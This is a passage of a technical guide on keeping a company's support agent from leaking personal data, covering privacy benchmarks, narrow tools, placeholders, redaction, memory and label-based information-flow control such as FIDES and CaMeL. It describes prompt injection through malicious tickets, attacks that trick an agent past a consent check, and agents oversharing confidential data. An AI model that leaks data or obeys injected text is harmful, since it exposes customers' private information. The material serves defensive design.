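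*AgentCIScope* linked each detail its agents should have withheld to a provision of one of seven privacy laws. Agents broke the general provisions of the GDPR more often than HIPAA or the GDPR's special rules on sensitive categories such as health. A language model decided whether each leak had occurred, so these aren't legal findings. But they suggest that a company shouldn't assume an agent that is careful with medical data is equally careful with a customer's travel plans.

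### How well models judge what to share

Without a policy engine, a company would be relying on the model to apply the rules, or simply to be discreet. The most recent large test gives little support for trusting its discretion. *AgentCIScope* ran 12 agents on 936 office tasks without telling them the privacy rules. Claude Opus 5 leaked protected information in 32.5% of the tasks when it ran in Claude Code and 43.6% when it ran in the OpenClaw agent software, so the software around the model mattered too. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of the tasks in OpenClaw, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4% in Google's agent software. All the agents completed at least 93% of their tasks, so general incompetence doesn't explain the leaks.

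These results are for hard cases. The researchers worded the tasks to invite oversharing and kept only those on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. Agents would presumably leak less often in ordinary use.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office tasks, which were not selected in this way. In each task, the agent could find four items the recipient needed and four it should withhold. In one, an employee asks for a bigger budget for computing hardware, and the agent tells the department head that the team plays games when the machines are down. GPT-5 disclosed at least one sensitive item in 27.8% of tasks, and rates across the nine models ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the information the recipients needed. GPT-5's rate nearly doubled when the user listed places to look without filtering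 them.

The risk of a leak grows with repeated use, even when the rate per task is small. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 had improperly disclosed 0.1% of a person's facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of a leak, the probability of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 1% per ticket, a support agent has a 63% chance of at least one leak in 100 tickets.

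Agents also leak more often with live tools than prepared examples suggest. PrivacyLens, a 2024 test, gives the model a prepared record of earlier tool calls. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran cases from this test with real Gmail and Notion accounts through MCP, a version they called PrivacyLens-Live. OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4% of the prepared cases and 26.3% of the live ones. In the live runs, some tool calls failed or repeated earlier ones, and the agent sometimes retrieved a confidential plan but not the public presentation it should have used.

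Earlier tests often only asked a model whether sharing something would be proper, which can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues repeated the original PrivacyLens test, the model identified private information 98% of the time but still leaked it in 33% of cases. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy once it had a task to finish.

*AgentDAM* reports a similar gap, but its comparison seems to contain an error, because the figures it gives for privacy in action are identical to the agents' task-success scores. If we instead use the privacy scores from the paper's main results, GPT-4o did worse in action than when asked (64% against 92%), but both Llama models did better. The gap therefore appears in some models but not all.

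### Privacy instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to put the rules, or at least a warning, in the model's instructions. In *AgentDAM*, a prompt that listed sensitive categories and showed worked examples cut GPT-4o's leaks from 36% of tasks to 9%, while its task success fell from 46% to 42%. Later results are less encouraging. Fu and colleagues found that a general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced GPT-5's leak rate only from 27.8% to 21.3%, while the share of needed information it passed on fell from 93% to 81%. Mireshghallah and colleagues saw the same trade-off, as stricter wording mostly made GPT-5 say less about everything.

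A more structured prompt can do better. Wang and colleagues had the model list every transfer it was about to make, describe each by the five parameters of contextual integrity, and decide whether each was proper before writing the message. In the live MCP test, this cut o3's leak rate from 26.3% to between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on where they placed the check. In 36 harder cases with three tools and a second agent, the rate fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%. Fu and colleagues tried a related method on GPT-5 and still saw violations in 22.1% of tasks. The models and tasks differ, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to the support agent.

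Wang and colleagues examined 36 of the remaining leaks in DeepSeek-R1. In 18, the model misjudged what was proper to include. In another 11, it judged correctly but included the information anyway. Software that removed whatever the model had marked as improper could have stopped those 11, but not the 18.

### Where a model's judgement belongs

The best argument for filtering with a model is that it can take meaning into account. A pattern filter would normally let through `patients.csv` or the name of a cancer hospital. *ToolMinimize* includes an optional step in which a model removes irrelevant details from free text. In the paper's own scenarios, this step raised the reduction in exposed data from 71% to 91%.

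Attackers can manipulate a model's judgement about what to share. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a detailed prompt that told an agent to verify who was asking and obtain consent before sharing anything. The agent leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items under the attacks the prompt's designers had anticipated, and 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks. None of the three used prompt injection. One presented the request as a contribution to a shared document, so the model didn't recognise it as a request for information and never began the consent check. The control failed because the model decided whether it applied. The paper's own defence, FLOWSEAL, checks every outgoing call outside the model's conversation and kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3%.

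Retraining can also change a model's judgement. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness can lead a model to bring up private matters where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes its support model to give fuller answers should repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

For the support agent, these results favour letting the policy engine apply the table and giving a model a narrower job. A separate model can review free text that the rules would otherwise let through, but it should only be able to make the outcome stricter. It could hold an email because `patients.csv` is revealing, but it could not approve an address that the table excludes. It should receive the outgoing message and the rule, but not the ticket or conversation, where someone may have tried to persuade the agent. A false alarm leaves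 a legitimate email waiting for an employee, and the fixed rules on addresses and fields still apply if the model misses something.

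## Keeping unneeded data out of the agent's context

Rules for outgoing calls can fail, but an agent can't pass on data it never received. If no tool gives the support agent a customer's home address, the agent can't email that address to the hosting supplier, even if a malicious ticket contains instructions to do so.

The most reliable way to keep data out of the agent's context is to use a tool whose code returns only a few fields. Using a detector to find personal details in free text is the least reliable way, because every detail it misses enters the context.

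### A tool that returns four fields

To find out why an export fails, the support agent needs four of the 40 fields in a customer's record: the hosting account number, the plan, the product version and the export limit. The company can replace `read_customer` with a tool that returns only those:

```python
def get_export_details(session):
    try:
        customer = find_customer_for_ticket(session.ticket_id)
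        return {
            "hosting_account": customer.hosting_account,
            "plan": customer.plan,
            "product_version": customer.product_version,
            "export_limit_gb": customer.export_limit_gb,
        }
    except Exception:
        return {"error": "LOOKUP_FAILED"}
```

The code lists by name each field it returns. If it returned the whole record except for a list of forbidden fields, a new "date of birth" column would reach the agent as soon as someone added it to the database.

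Agents tend to forward much of the data that a broad tool returns. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returns the full transaction record, and the agent also sends the auditor the card number and security code. Retrieved data is over-exposed when it reaches a third party although the task doesn't need it and the user didn't ask to send it. A narrow tool returns less data, so less can reach a third party, whatever the model decides to send.

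The researchers tested five agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and found over-exposed data in 759 of 2,337 paths from one tool to another (32.48%). In those cases, 79.57% of the fields the agents sent were unneeded. The researchers wrote prompts to trigger each path and had a panel of language models judge the results, so the rate may not be the same for ordinary requests. But the high share of unneeded fields suggests that agents often copy whole records instead of selecting the fields they need.

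Narrow tools take more work, since a billing question needs different fields and therefore another tool. They also protect little if one of the four fields is a free-text "notes" column. `read_ticket` can't work this way because the agent has to read what the customer wrote.

### Taking the customer from the session

`get_export_details` takes no arguments from the model. The application supplies `session`, which contains the number of the ticket the employee opened, and the code uses that number to find the customer. With `read_customer`, the model chooses the record, so a malicious ticket could include instructions to look up another customer's record.

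Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, calls the usual design an anti-pattern in *Securing AI agents and tool calls*. In its example, a notes app tells the model the logged-in user's ID and offers a tool that fetches notes for any ID. The user can ask for the notes of user 1234, and the tool will return them. In the corrected version, software verifies the login token sent with the request and passes the ID from that token directly to the tool, so the model can still decide when to fetch notes but can't choose whose notes to fetch.

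In the support company, the logged-in user is an employee, not the customer. The application therefore has to take the employee's identity from the login and the ticket number from the page where the employee started the task, then check that this employee may open this ticket. If it took the ticket number from the conversation, the model could once again choose which record to open.

Firebase also recommends that the tool call the database with the user's own credential instead of an administrator's. The database can then still deny access if a bug makes the tool request the wrong record.

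### What servers return by accident

A tool can return the right four fields and still leak a password through an error message. A database error, for example, may include the full connection string, so `get_export_details` returns a fixed code when it fails. Engineers can look up the details in the server's log, which shouldn't contain the password either.

Yan and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the survey that flagged 1,317 of 10,655 MCP servers (12.4%). Their program, MCPPrivacyDetector, examines source code without running it, a method called static analysis. It first converts each server's code into a database, so that similar queries work across five programming languages. It then marks sensitive values, such as a variable named `api_key` or the contents of a credentials file, and discards lookalikes such as `tokens_used`, a counter. Finally, it traces each sensitive value through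 assignments, function calls and object fields to check whether the value can reach a log, an outbound request or a tool result.

Most of the flags concern logs:

| What the program found | Servers |
|---|---|
| Passwords, keys or tokens written to a log or console | 1,110 |
| Personal data written to a log or console | 628 |
| A secret written into the code itself | 293 |
| Sensitive data reaching an outbound request or tool result | 43 |
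| Code that reads a sensitive file | 18 |
| Contents of a sensitive file reaching an outbound request or tool result | 10 |

A server can appear in several rows, so at most 53 servers, or 0.5% of the total, had a flagged path to an outbound request or tool result. The 12.4% figure therefore mainly reflects flagged paths to logs, and is weak evidence of how often servers put secrets into an agent's context.

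A flagged path may also never leak anything, because the code runs only when debugging is on, the value is a dummy, or nobody unauthorised reads the log. One of the paper's case studies is a server that puts its Brave Search key in a request header, which looks like ordinary authentication.

The researchers checked 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They also report no missed leaks, but checking flagged servers can't reveal leaks in the servers the program didn't flag. Because the program relies heavily on names, it would probably not flag a tool that returns all 40 customer fields in a variable called `row`. So a clean result doesn't replace calling each tool, including with inputs that make it fail, and reading the output.

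If another company runs the server, the support company can't correct its code, but it can write a small server that calls the outside one and forwards only the fields the agent needs.

### Placeholders that software fills in later

An agent often has to use a value without needing to see it. To answer the customer who filed ticket 4812, the agent must fill in the `to` field, but it doesn't need to see the email address. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an MCP client that replaces personal data in a tool result with placeholders and keeps the originals in a lookup table. When the agent uses a placeholder in a later call, the client replaces it with the original value.

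Suppose the client has replaced the customer's name and address with `[PERSON_1]` and `[EMAIL_1]`. The model proposes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "[EMAIL_1]",
    "subject": "Your failed exports",
    "body": "Dear [PERSON_1], exports over 2 GB are failing."
  }
}
```

The client looks up both placeholders, has the policy engine check the real address, and sends this to the mail server:

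```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "niamh@oneill-dental.example",
    "subject": "Your failed exports",
    "body": "Dear Niamh O'Neill, exports over 2 GB are failing."
  }
}
```

If the mail server replies "Sent to niamh@oneill-dental.example", the client has to replace the address again before the reply enters the context. The model provider then never receives the customer's name or address.

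Placeholders alone don't stop sensitive data from reaching the wrong recipient. If the model writes `[PERSON_1]` in its email to the hosting supplier, a client that restores every placeholder will give the supplier the customer's name. Before the client restores a placeholder, the policy engine must check that the recipient may see the value behind it. This is easier than looking for names in free text, because the lookup table can record what each placeholder stands for and where it came from.

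The form of the placeholder that replaces a sensitive value affects how well the agent works. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) gave four models 200 synthetic tasks involving files and code. With generic placeholders, every model completed only 2.5% of the tasks. Placeholders that named each value's type raised this to between 20.5% and 38.5%. The SlotGuard method, which also keeps the structure of file paths, reached 89.5% to 100%, close to the 93.5% to 100% achieved with the original text. It would turn `/exports/oneill-dental/patients.csv` into something like `/exports/[CUSTOMER_1]/[FILE_1].csv`, so the model can still see that the file is a CSV in the exports folder. Ordinary emails depend less on such structure, so plain placeholders would probably do less harm there.

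Placeholders also have to be consistent. The scheme in *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives "Andre Kowalczyk" the same number throughout a document but gives "Andre" alone a different one, so a model could take the two names for different people.

Models sometimes change placeholders or invent new ones. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026), two small models wrote 760 summaries and replies from UK documents. The models altered 65 placeholders, and the software restored all of them because it tolerated changes such as a missing bracket. Only one other placeholder failed. But the models also invented 21 placeholders that stood for nothing. A customer might receive an email containing an invented placeholder such as "[ORG_2]", so the client should reject any call with a placeholder that isn't in its table.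 The software did worse in Russian, restoring only 94.6% of name placeholders correctly, mainly because it chose the wrong grammatical forms.

Another option is to replace each value with a realistic fake. In a trial of 100 queries, *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that a model trying to recover the originals recovered none from text with fakes and 1.53% from text with visible placeholders. But a fake email address may belong to a real person, who would receive the message if the software failed to restore the original. A visible placeholder is safer for email addresses because the failure would be obvious. Some labelling systems go further and keep whole tool results out of the agent's context, either by storing them in variables or by showing them only to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

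### Processing bulk data in code

Suppose an employee asks how many customers have had failed exports since Monday. The agent could read 3,000 tickets into its context, or it could write a short program that reads them and returns one number. In an example from Anthropic, a program reads a 10,000-row spreadsheet and passes only five rows to the model.

A program can also move a document between tools without passing its text through the model. When an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to the sales system Salesforce by calling the tools directly, the text passes through the model twice, first as the result of one call and then as an argument to another. Willison (2025) thinks using a program is sensible, but notes that Anthropic published no code to implement the approach.

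This protection depends on what the program prints. According to Anthropic, the agent sees only what "you explicitly log or return", but the agent writes the program and may print entire rows to find a bug. An instruction in a malicious ticket could make it do the same. The company should have other software restrict the output to counts and a few approved fields. It also has to run the agent's program in a sandbox, with limits and monitoring that direct tool calls don't need.

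For a common question, a fixed tool such as `count_failed_exports(since)` gives the same answer without running code the model wrote. Even a count can reveal something about a person if the group is small enough, so the tool could refuse to report on groups below a minimum size.

### Redaction and its error rates

Free text still has to reach the agent in some form. Redaction uses a detector to find personal data in the text, then removes or replaces it. Placeholders depend on the same detectors unless the value comes from a known field, such as the sender's address.

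A detector's recall is the share of personal details it finds. If 1,000 tickets contain six personal details each, a detector with 95% recall leaves 300 of the 6,000 details exposed. If it missed each detail independently, about 26% of the tickets would still contain at least one, since 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.26.

Published recall figures vary widely with the text tested. Yashwant and colleagues tested Presidio, a free toolkit originally from Microsoft, on 100 synthetic CVs with the same layout. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) used more than 10,000 customer-service conversations. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic texts in 25 languages. OpenAI published its own result for Privacy Filter, a small free model, and Uppala (2026) then tested the model on 32 datasets in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*.

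| Detector | Text | Recall | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | CVs in one layout | 100% | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Presidio | Customer-service chats | 56% | Albanese and colleagues |
| Google DLP | Customer-service chats | 65% | Albanese and colleagues |
| GPT-oss 20B, run locally | Customer-service chats | 99% | Albanese and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter | A public synthetic dataset | 98% | OpenAI |
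| Privacy Filter | English customer-support text | 84% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | English financial text | 49% | Uppala |
| Presidio | Most sensitive details, 25 languages | 7% | Vats and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Most sensitive details, 25 languages | 77% | Vats and colleagues |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Uppala counts a detail as found only if the detector marks exactly the right characters, and Vats and colleagues require the right category, so some details that redaction would have hidden count as misses in both studies. The 99% result overstates how well redaction would work for the agent, because the prompt told the model to replace every number. That would also change the "2 GB" in ticket 4812, which the agent needs to diagnose the fault.

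Datasets also define personal data differently. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" labelled as containing a passport number, though it never mentions a passport. When they had a model relabel the dataset under stricter definitions, it rejected 59% to 86% of the original labels in five categories. Two other models agreed with about 70% of a sample of these rejections. A company therefore has to measure recall on its own tickets, as OpenAI (2026) recommends in the model card for Privacy Filter. OpenAI also warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity, and recommends keeping human review for sensitive work such as medical or legal cases.

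The longer a document is, the more likely a tool is to miss at least one sensitive value in it. In Beskorovainyi's test on 1,000 synthetic UK documents, the best existing tool found 95.4% of structured identifiers, such as card numbers, and 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations. But 58.3% of the documents still showed at least one complete value, because each contained about 26 on average. This happened in 38.3% of clean documents and 86.0% of those with typos and odd number formats. Beskorovainyi's own software reduced the overall share to 0.2%, partly by hiding every occurrence of a name after detecting it once. However, he developed the software on documents from the same generator and didn't test it on real ones.

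The support company can improve recall with little computation by searching tickets for the customer's known name, as the policy engine does with outgoing emails. In Yashwant and colleagues' test, this search and a set of patterns together found 88.9% of the personal data. They missed only the names of people the CV's owner had listed as references. In a ticket, the equivalent is the name of a colleague or patient whom the customer mentions. A model that recognises names, used alongside the other two methods, caught the references' names too. It took about 13 milliseconds, against nine seconds for a typical call to the main model, so leaving it out would save little time.

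Redaction can also remove information the agent needs. On the customer-support text, only 46% of Privacy Filter's detections exactly matched labeled personal data. The model card lists hashes and sample credentials among the harmless strings the filter may remove, and either could matter in a fault report.

Albanese and colleagues measured how deleting or replacing personal data affected answers to questions about the people and accounts in 50 conversations. When an aggressive method deleted 98% of the personal data, GPT-3.5 answered only 26% of the questions correctly. When the same method used substitutes instead, GPT-3.5 answered 75% correctly. With the local model's substitutes, 96% of the answers were correct after software had restored the original data in them. GPT-3.5 is very old, but a newer model couldn't report a deleted name either.

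### Identifying people from what remains

Even a detector with perfect recall for names and numbers would let through a description such as "the dental practice by the harbour".

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well AI agents exploit such clues. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, removed direct identifiers and asked agents with web search to name each person. The five best configurations succeeded in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. The researchers then masked named entities, such as places and organisations, in a sample of the interviews that agents had identified. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

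All these people had public profiles, and the sample excluded interviews that no agent had identified, so the rate for ordinary customers should be much lower. But other kinds of text can identify people too. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous online accounts by their text, finding up to 68% of the true matches with 90% precision. The support company should therefore apply the same destination rules to redacted tickets as to the originals, instead of treating them as public.

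### Memory and long sessions

Even if a company limits the data the agent receives for each ticket, details from an earlier ticket can remain in its context. If an employee handles tickets 4812 and 4813 in the same session, the agent still has the first customer's details while it writes to the second customer. Starting a new session for each ticket prevents this.

Long-term memory undoes that separation. According to *PersistBench* (2026), many assistants insert everything they remember about a user into each new session. Injected instructions can also persist in memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes attacks in which such an instruction has no effect for many routine sessions, until the user discusses something sensitive.

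Memory can also make users reveal more. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users who each had 80 sessions with a support agent. The agent summarised every session, and in half the setups it could read its earlier summaries. With all four models tested, the summaries eventually revealed more about users' age, income and other attributes when the agent could read earlier ones. The agent mentioned an earlier detail, the user confirmed it or let it pass, and the next summary recorded it again, sometimes more precisely. Users couldn't easily avoid this, because correcting a wrong guess also reveals the right answer.

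Memory improved the agent's answers, but filtering what users said removed much of that improvement. A short instruction not to state or assume personal attributes worked better, reducing exposure to about the level without memory while keeping most of the benefit. These users were simulated, though memory also increased exposure in a pilot with eight people. The instruction works only if the model follows it, and the summaries still contain whatever users volunteer.

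The support company can limit the agent's memory more strictly by storing a few fixed fields, such as the product version and preferred contact hours, instead of free-text summaries. Software should file these fields under the customer, load them only for that customer's tickets and delete them after a set period. Fixed fields also leave little room to store an instruction from a malicious ticket.

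Saved placeholders need similar care. If `[PERSON_1]` is saved to memory and the next session restarts its numbering, the client could replace it with a different customer's name. SlotGuard avoids this by deriving its identifiers from a secret key that changes with each session. An old placeholder then matches nothing in the new lookup table, and the software does not fill it in.

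## Labelling data and checking each tool call against the labels

Software that searches outgoing messages for known names can miss sensitive text that the model has reworded. Information-flow control instead tracks where the text came from. Software labels each piece of data the agent reads, carries the label over to whatever the model writes from that data, and checks it before a tool call sends anything. Dorothy Denning published the method's mathematics for conventional programs in 1976. Labels are harder to carry over in a language model because nobody can see exactly which data a sentence came from.

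### How labels combine

A label has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two rules to work out the label of anything derived from several sources:

- Only people who may read every source may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a summary of both are {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.
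- The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted.

A transfer passes if every recipient is in the reader set. Every member of a shared channel counts as a recipient.

Any part of the context may have influenced what the model writes, so the software gives each output the combined label of the whole context. This label is often stricter than necessary.

In Microsoft's inbox example, Alex's agent might reveal the sales figures in Priya's email when it replies to Marco. The readers of Priya's email are {Alex, Priya} and the readers of Marco's are {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Marco isn't in that set, so the agent isn't allowed to send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the reply's permitted readers would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the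 agent could send it.

The software can stop this leak without recognising a sales figure, so it would also stop a reply to Marco that said only "Thursday works for me".

### Microsoft's prototypes

Microsoft has built labels into several products as prototypes. The labels go in the `_meta` field of MCP messages, where software that doesn't use them can ignore them. In the support company, a labelled call might look like this:

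```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "help@hosting-supplier.example",
    "body": "Exports over 2 GB are failing."
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": {
        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": ["support-staff", "oneill-dental"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `$` means the label covers the whole call. A longer path, such as `$.arguments.body`, would label just one argument. This call is untrusted because the agent has read a ticket that a customer wrote. The supplier isn't among the readers, so the call fails the check, even though the company wants the supplier to have this message.

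GitHub's MCP server can now label the files and issues it returns as "public" and "untrusted" if they come from public repositories, and "private" and "trusted" if they come from private ones. With these labels, the agent's context in the GitHub attack of May 2025 would have become both untrusted and private, and a policy can forbid posting publicly from such a context. Tasks that stay within public repositories, or within private ones, still run without interruption. Such a policy is more precise than Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session.

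The client has to use the labels too. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental mode that keeps one label for its context and updates it after every tool result. The mode enforces rules for only some of the GitHub server's tools and doesn't yet support other MCP servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can hide untrusted results from the main model, and it blocks calls that break the rules or holds them for a person to review.

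Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't provide them. Someone has to configure each tool by describing the structure of its results, writing a function that labels them, and choosing or writing a policy. The support company could do this for its five tools in a few days, but it would be a large project for a company with hundreds of tools.

### A policy that allows any message from a trusted context

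The policies are written in Rego, a language for access rules, and run outside the model. Microsoft's sample policy covers a tool that posts to a channel in Teams, its chat product. The policy looks up the channel's members, compares them with the message's readers, and decides as follows:

| Context | Every member may read the message | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Allow |
| Trusted | No | Allow |
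| Untrusted | Yes | Allow |
| Untrusted | No | Ask a person |

In a trusted context, the policy lets the agent post a message to people who aren't permitted to read it. Costa and colleagues say such releases "can be assumed to be intentional" on the user's part, because no outsider's text has reached the model. The policy still prevents text in a malicious ticket from causing the agent to post data in the wrong channel, unless a person approves the post.

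The policy doesn't stop the model's own mistakes. Suppose an employee asks the agent to post O'Neill Dental's export limit for the support team, and the agent has read only the customer database, which the company labels as trusted. If the model picks a channel that the hosting supplier's staff have joined, the policy allows the message. An email tool with the same policy might also allow the reply to Marco. If Alex's company labels email from colleagues as trusted, the agent is in a trusted context and the policy doesn't check the reader sets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule and states that its guarantees don't cover errors a model makes without an attacker. This is a serious gap because agents often overshare in ordinary office tests.

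The support company can close this gap by deleting the rule for trusted contexts, so that a person must confirm any message to a recipient outside the reader set. Employees would then have to confirm some messages they had clearly requested. The extra work would be small, because most of the agent's tasks begin with a ticket, and tickets are untrusted, so the rule already doesn't apply to those tasks.

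### Labels and hints that come from the server

MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools. `readOnlyHint` means that a tool changes nothing, `openWorldHint` that it deals with the outside world, and `destructiveHint` that it may delete or overwrite something. Microsoft suggests using these hints where nobody has written a policy:

| Hints on the tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read-only, not open-world | Always allow |
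| Read-only, open-world | Allow if every argument is public |
| Destructive | Ask a person |

The second rule would catch a customer's name in a `web_search` query, although the search only reads.

The weakness is that the server's developer writes the hints. If a malicious server marks a tool that forwards data to an outsider as read-only and not open-world, the first rule allows every call to that tool. The server could also label an attacker's text as trusted. Microsoft says an attacker can't manipulate the labels, but this is true only if the attacker doesn't control a server that supplies them. Costa and colleagues assume tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues exclude malicious ones from their guarantees.

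The support company should therefore set the hints and labels itself when it reviews a server, and keep them with the server's version number in its inventory. If an update changes a hint, the company's own value should apply until someone reviews the change. A server's hint can safely make a rule stricter, for example by requiring confirmation before a deletion.

### Hiding untrusted text from the model that plans

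One malicious ticket makes the agent's whole context untrusted, and the rules may then block most of what the agent needs to do. The dual-model pattern, which Willison described in 2023, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that calls tools. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools, and a quarantined model with no tool access reads the untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues built this pattern into FIDES, an agent that tracks labels. When a tool result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of ticket 4812 to be sent to a colleague:

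1. The planning model calls `read_ticket`, and the software stores the text as `#ticket_0`.
2. The planning model has the quarantined model summarise `#ticket_0`. The software stores the answer as `#summary_0`, with the ticket's label.
3. The planning model calls `send_email` with the colleague's address and `#summary_0` as the body. The policy engine checks the label, and the software fills in the text.

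An instruction in the ticket can spoil the summary, perhaps by making it empty, but it can't add a recipient because the planning model took the address from the employee's request.

Some tasks require the planning model to know what the text says. If the agent should reply only when a ticket reports a failed export, the quarantined model can return a yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction. The planning model can also read the whole variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

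The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with prompt injections. Using GPT-4o, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. With policy checks on, FIDES fell for none, but neither did the ordinary agent once it had labels and the same checks. Without checks, FIDES still fell for 21. The security therefore came from the checks, and the variables mainly helped the agent finish more of its work:

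| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about eight percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. Many failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids after the agent has read untrusted text.

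The comparison with an unchecked agent is a little unfair, because few companies would let such an agent send email or move money without approval. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many tasks each design completed without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. Labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES raised it to 50.1%. Their version, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1% by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so the model could avoid opening variables it didn't need.

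### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. The privileged model writes a complete program before the agent reads any data. For ticket 4812, the program might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(4812)
fault = ask_quarantined_model("What error stops the export?", ticket)
send_email(to="help@hosting-supplier.example", body=fault)
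```

A special interpreter runs the program and keeps a record with every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the record contains the value's sources and permitted readers, and policies written as Python functions check it at each tool call. A malicious ticket can change the contents of `fault`, but it can't change the address or add a second email. The ticket could still cause the customer's name to end up in `fault`. To stop that leak, a policy has to compare the permitted readers of `fault` with the recipient.

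The most recent large test, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), left those policies out. It adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran it with five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all of this improvement came from older models. CaMeL cut the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The test used fixed attacks, and the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every leading model tested.

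The agents also completed fewer tasks with CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, the completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so the researchers had to document the format of every tool's output in advance.

Turning on the data policies reduces task completion further. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with policies completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, about half as many as without them. There were only 16 tasks, so the exact figure means little. The paper also points out a gap in the label tracking. When a program fails, CaMeL has the privileged model write another one, which starts with a clean label even though error messages from the first attempt influenced it. CaMeL censors those messages to reduce the risk,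 but this comes with no formal guarantee.

Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent get job applicants' details from a database agent and pass a summary to a notification agent. All three used CaMeL. The coordinating agent put the summary into its written instruction, which the notification agent treated as trusted. As a result, an injection in the database caused the notification agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the data keeps its labels. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded, but completion of the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The support company needs the same separation if software carries findings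 from its first session to its second.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a quarantined model call tools even after reading untrusted text, provided that each call passes a label check. This suits longer tasks, such as looking up several related tickets, but makes security depend more on the checks.

### Labels on whole tools

FIDES and CaMeL both require changes to the agent. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, a master's thesis project at Brown University that runs in a gateway and leaves the agent unchanged. A developer or administrator labels the tools instead of the data. Each tool gets one "high" or "low" label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for where it writes. The gateway keeps one label for the whole session and updates it as the agent calls tools.

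Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the GitHub attack. Reading an issue in the public repository gives the session a low label, and the gateway then blocks access to private repositories. This stops the attack earlier than Microsoft's policy, which lets the agent read the private data but not publish it. It also prevents harmless work, such as comparing a public issue with private code at a developer's request.

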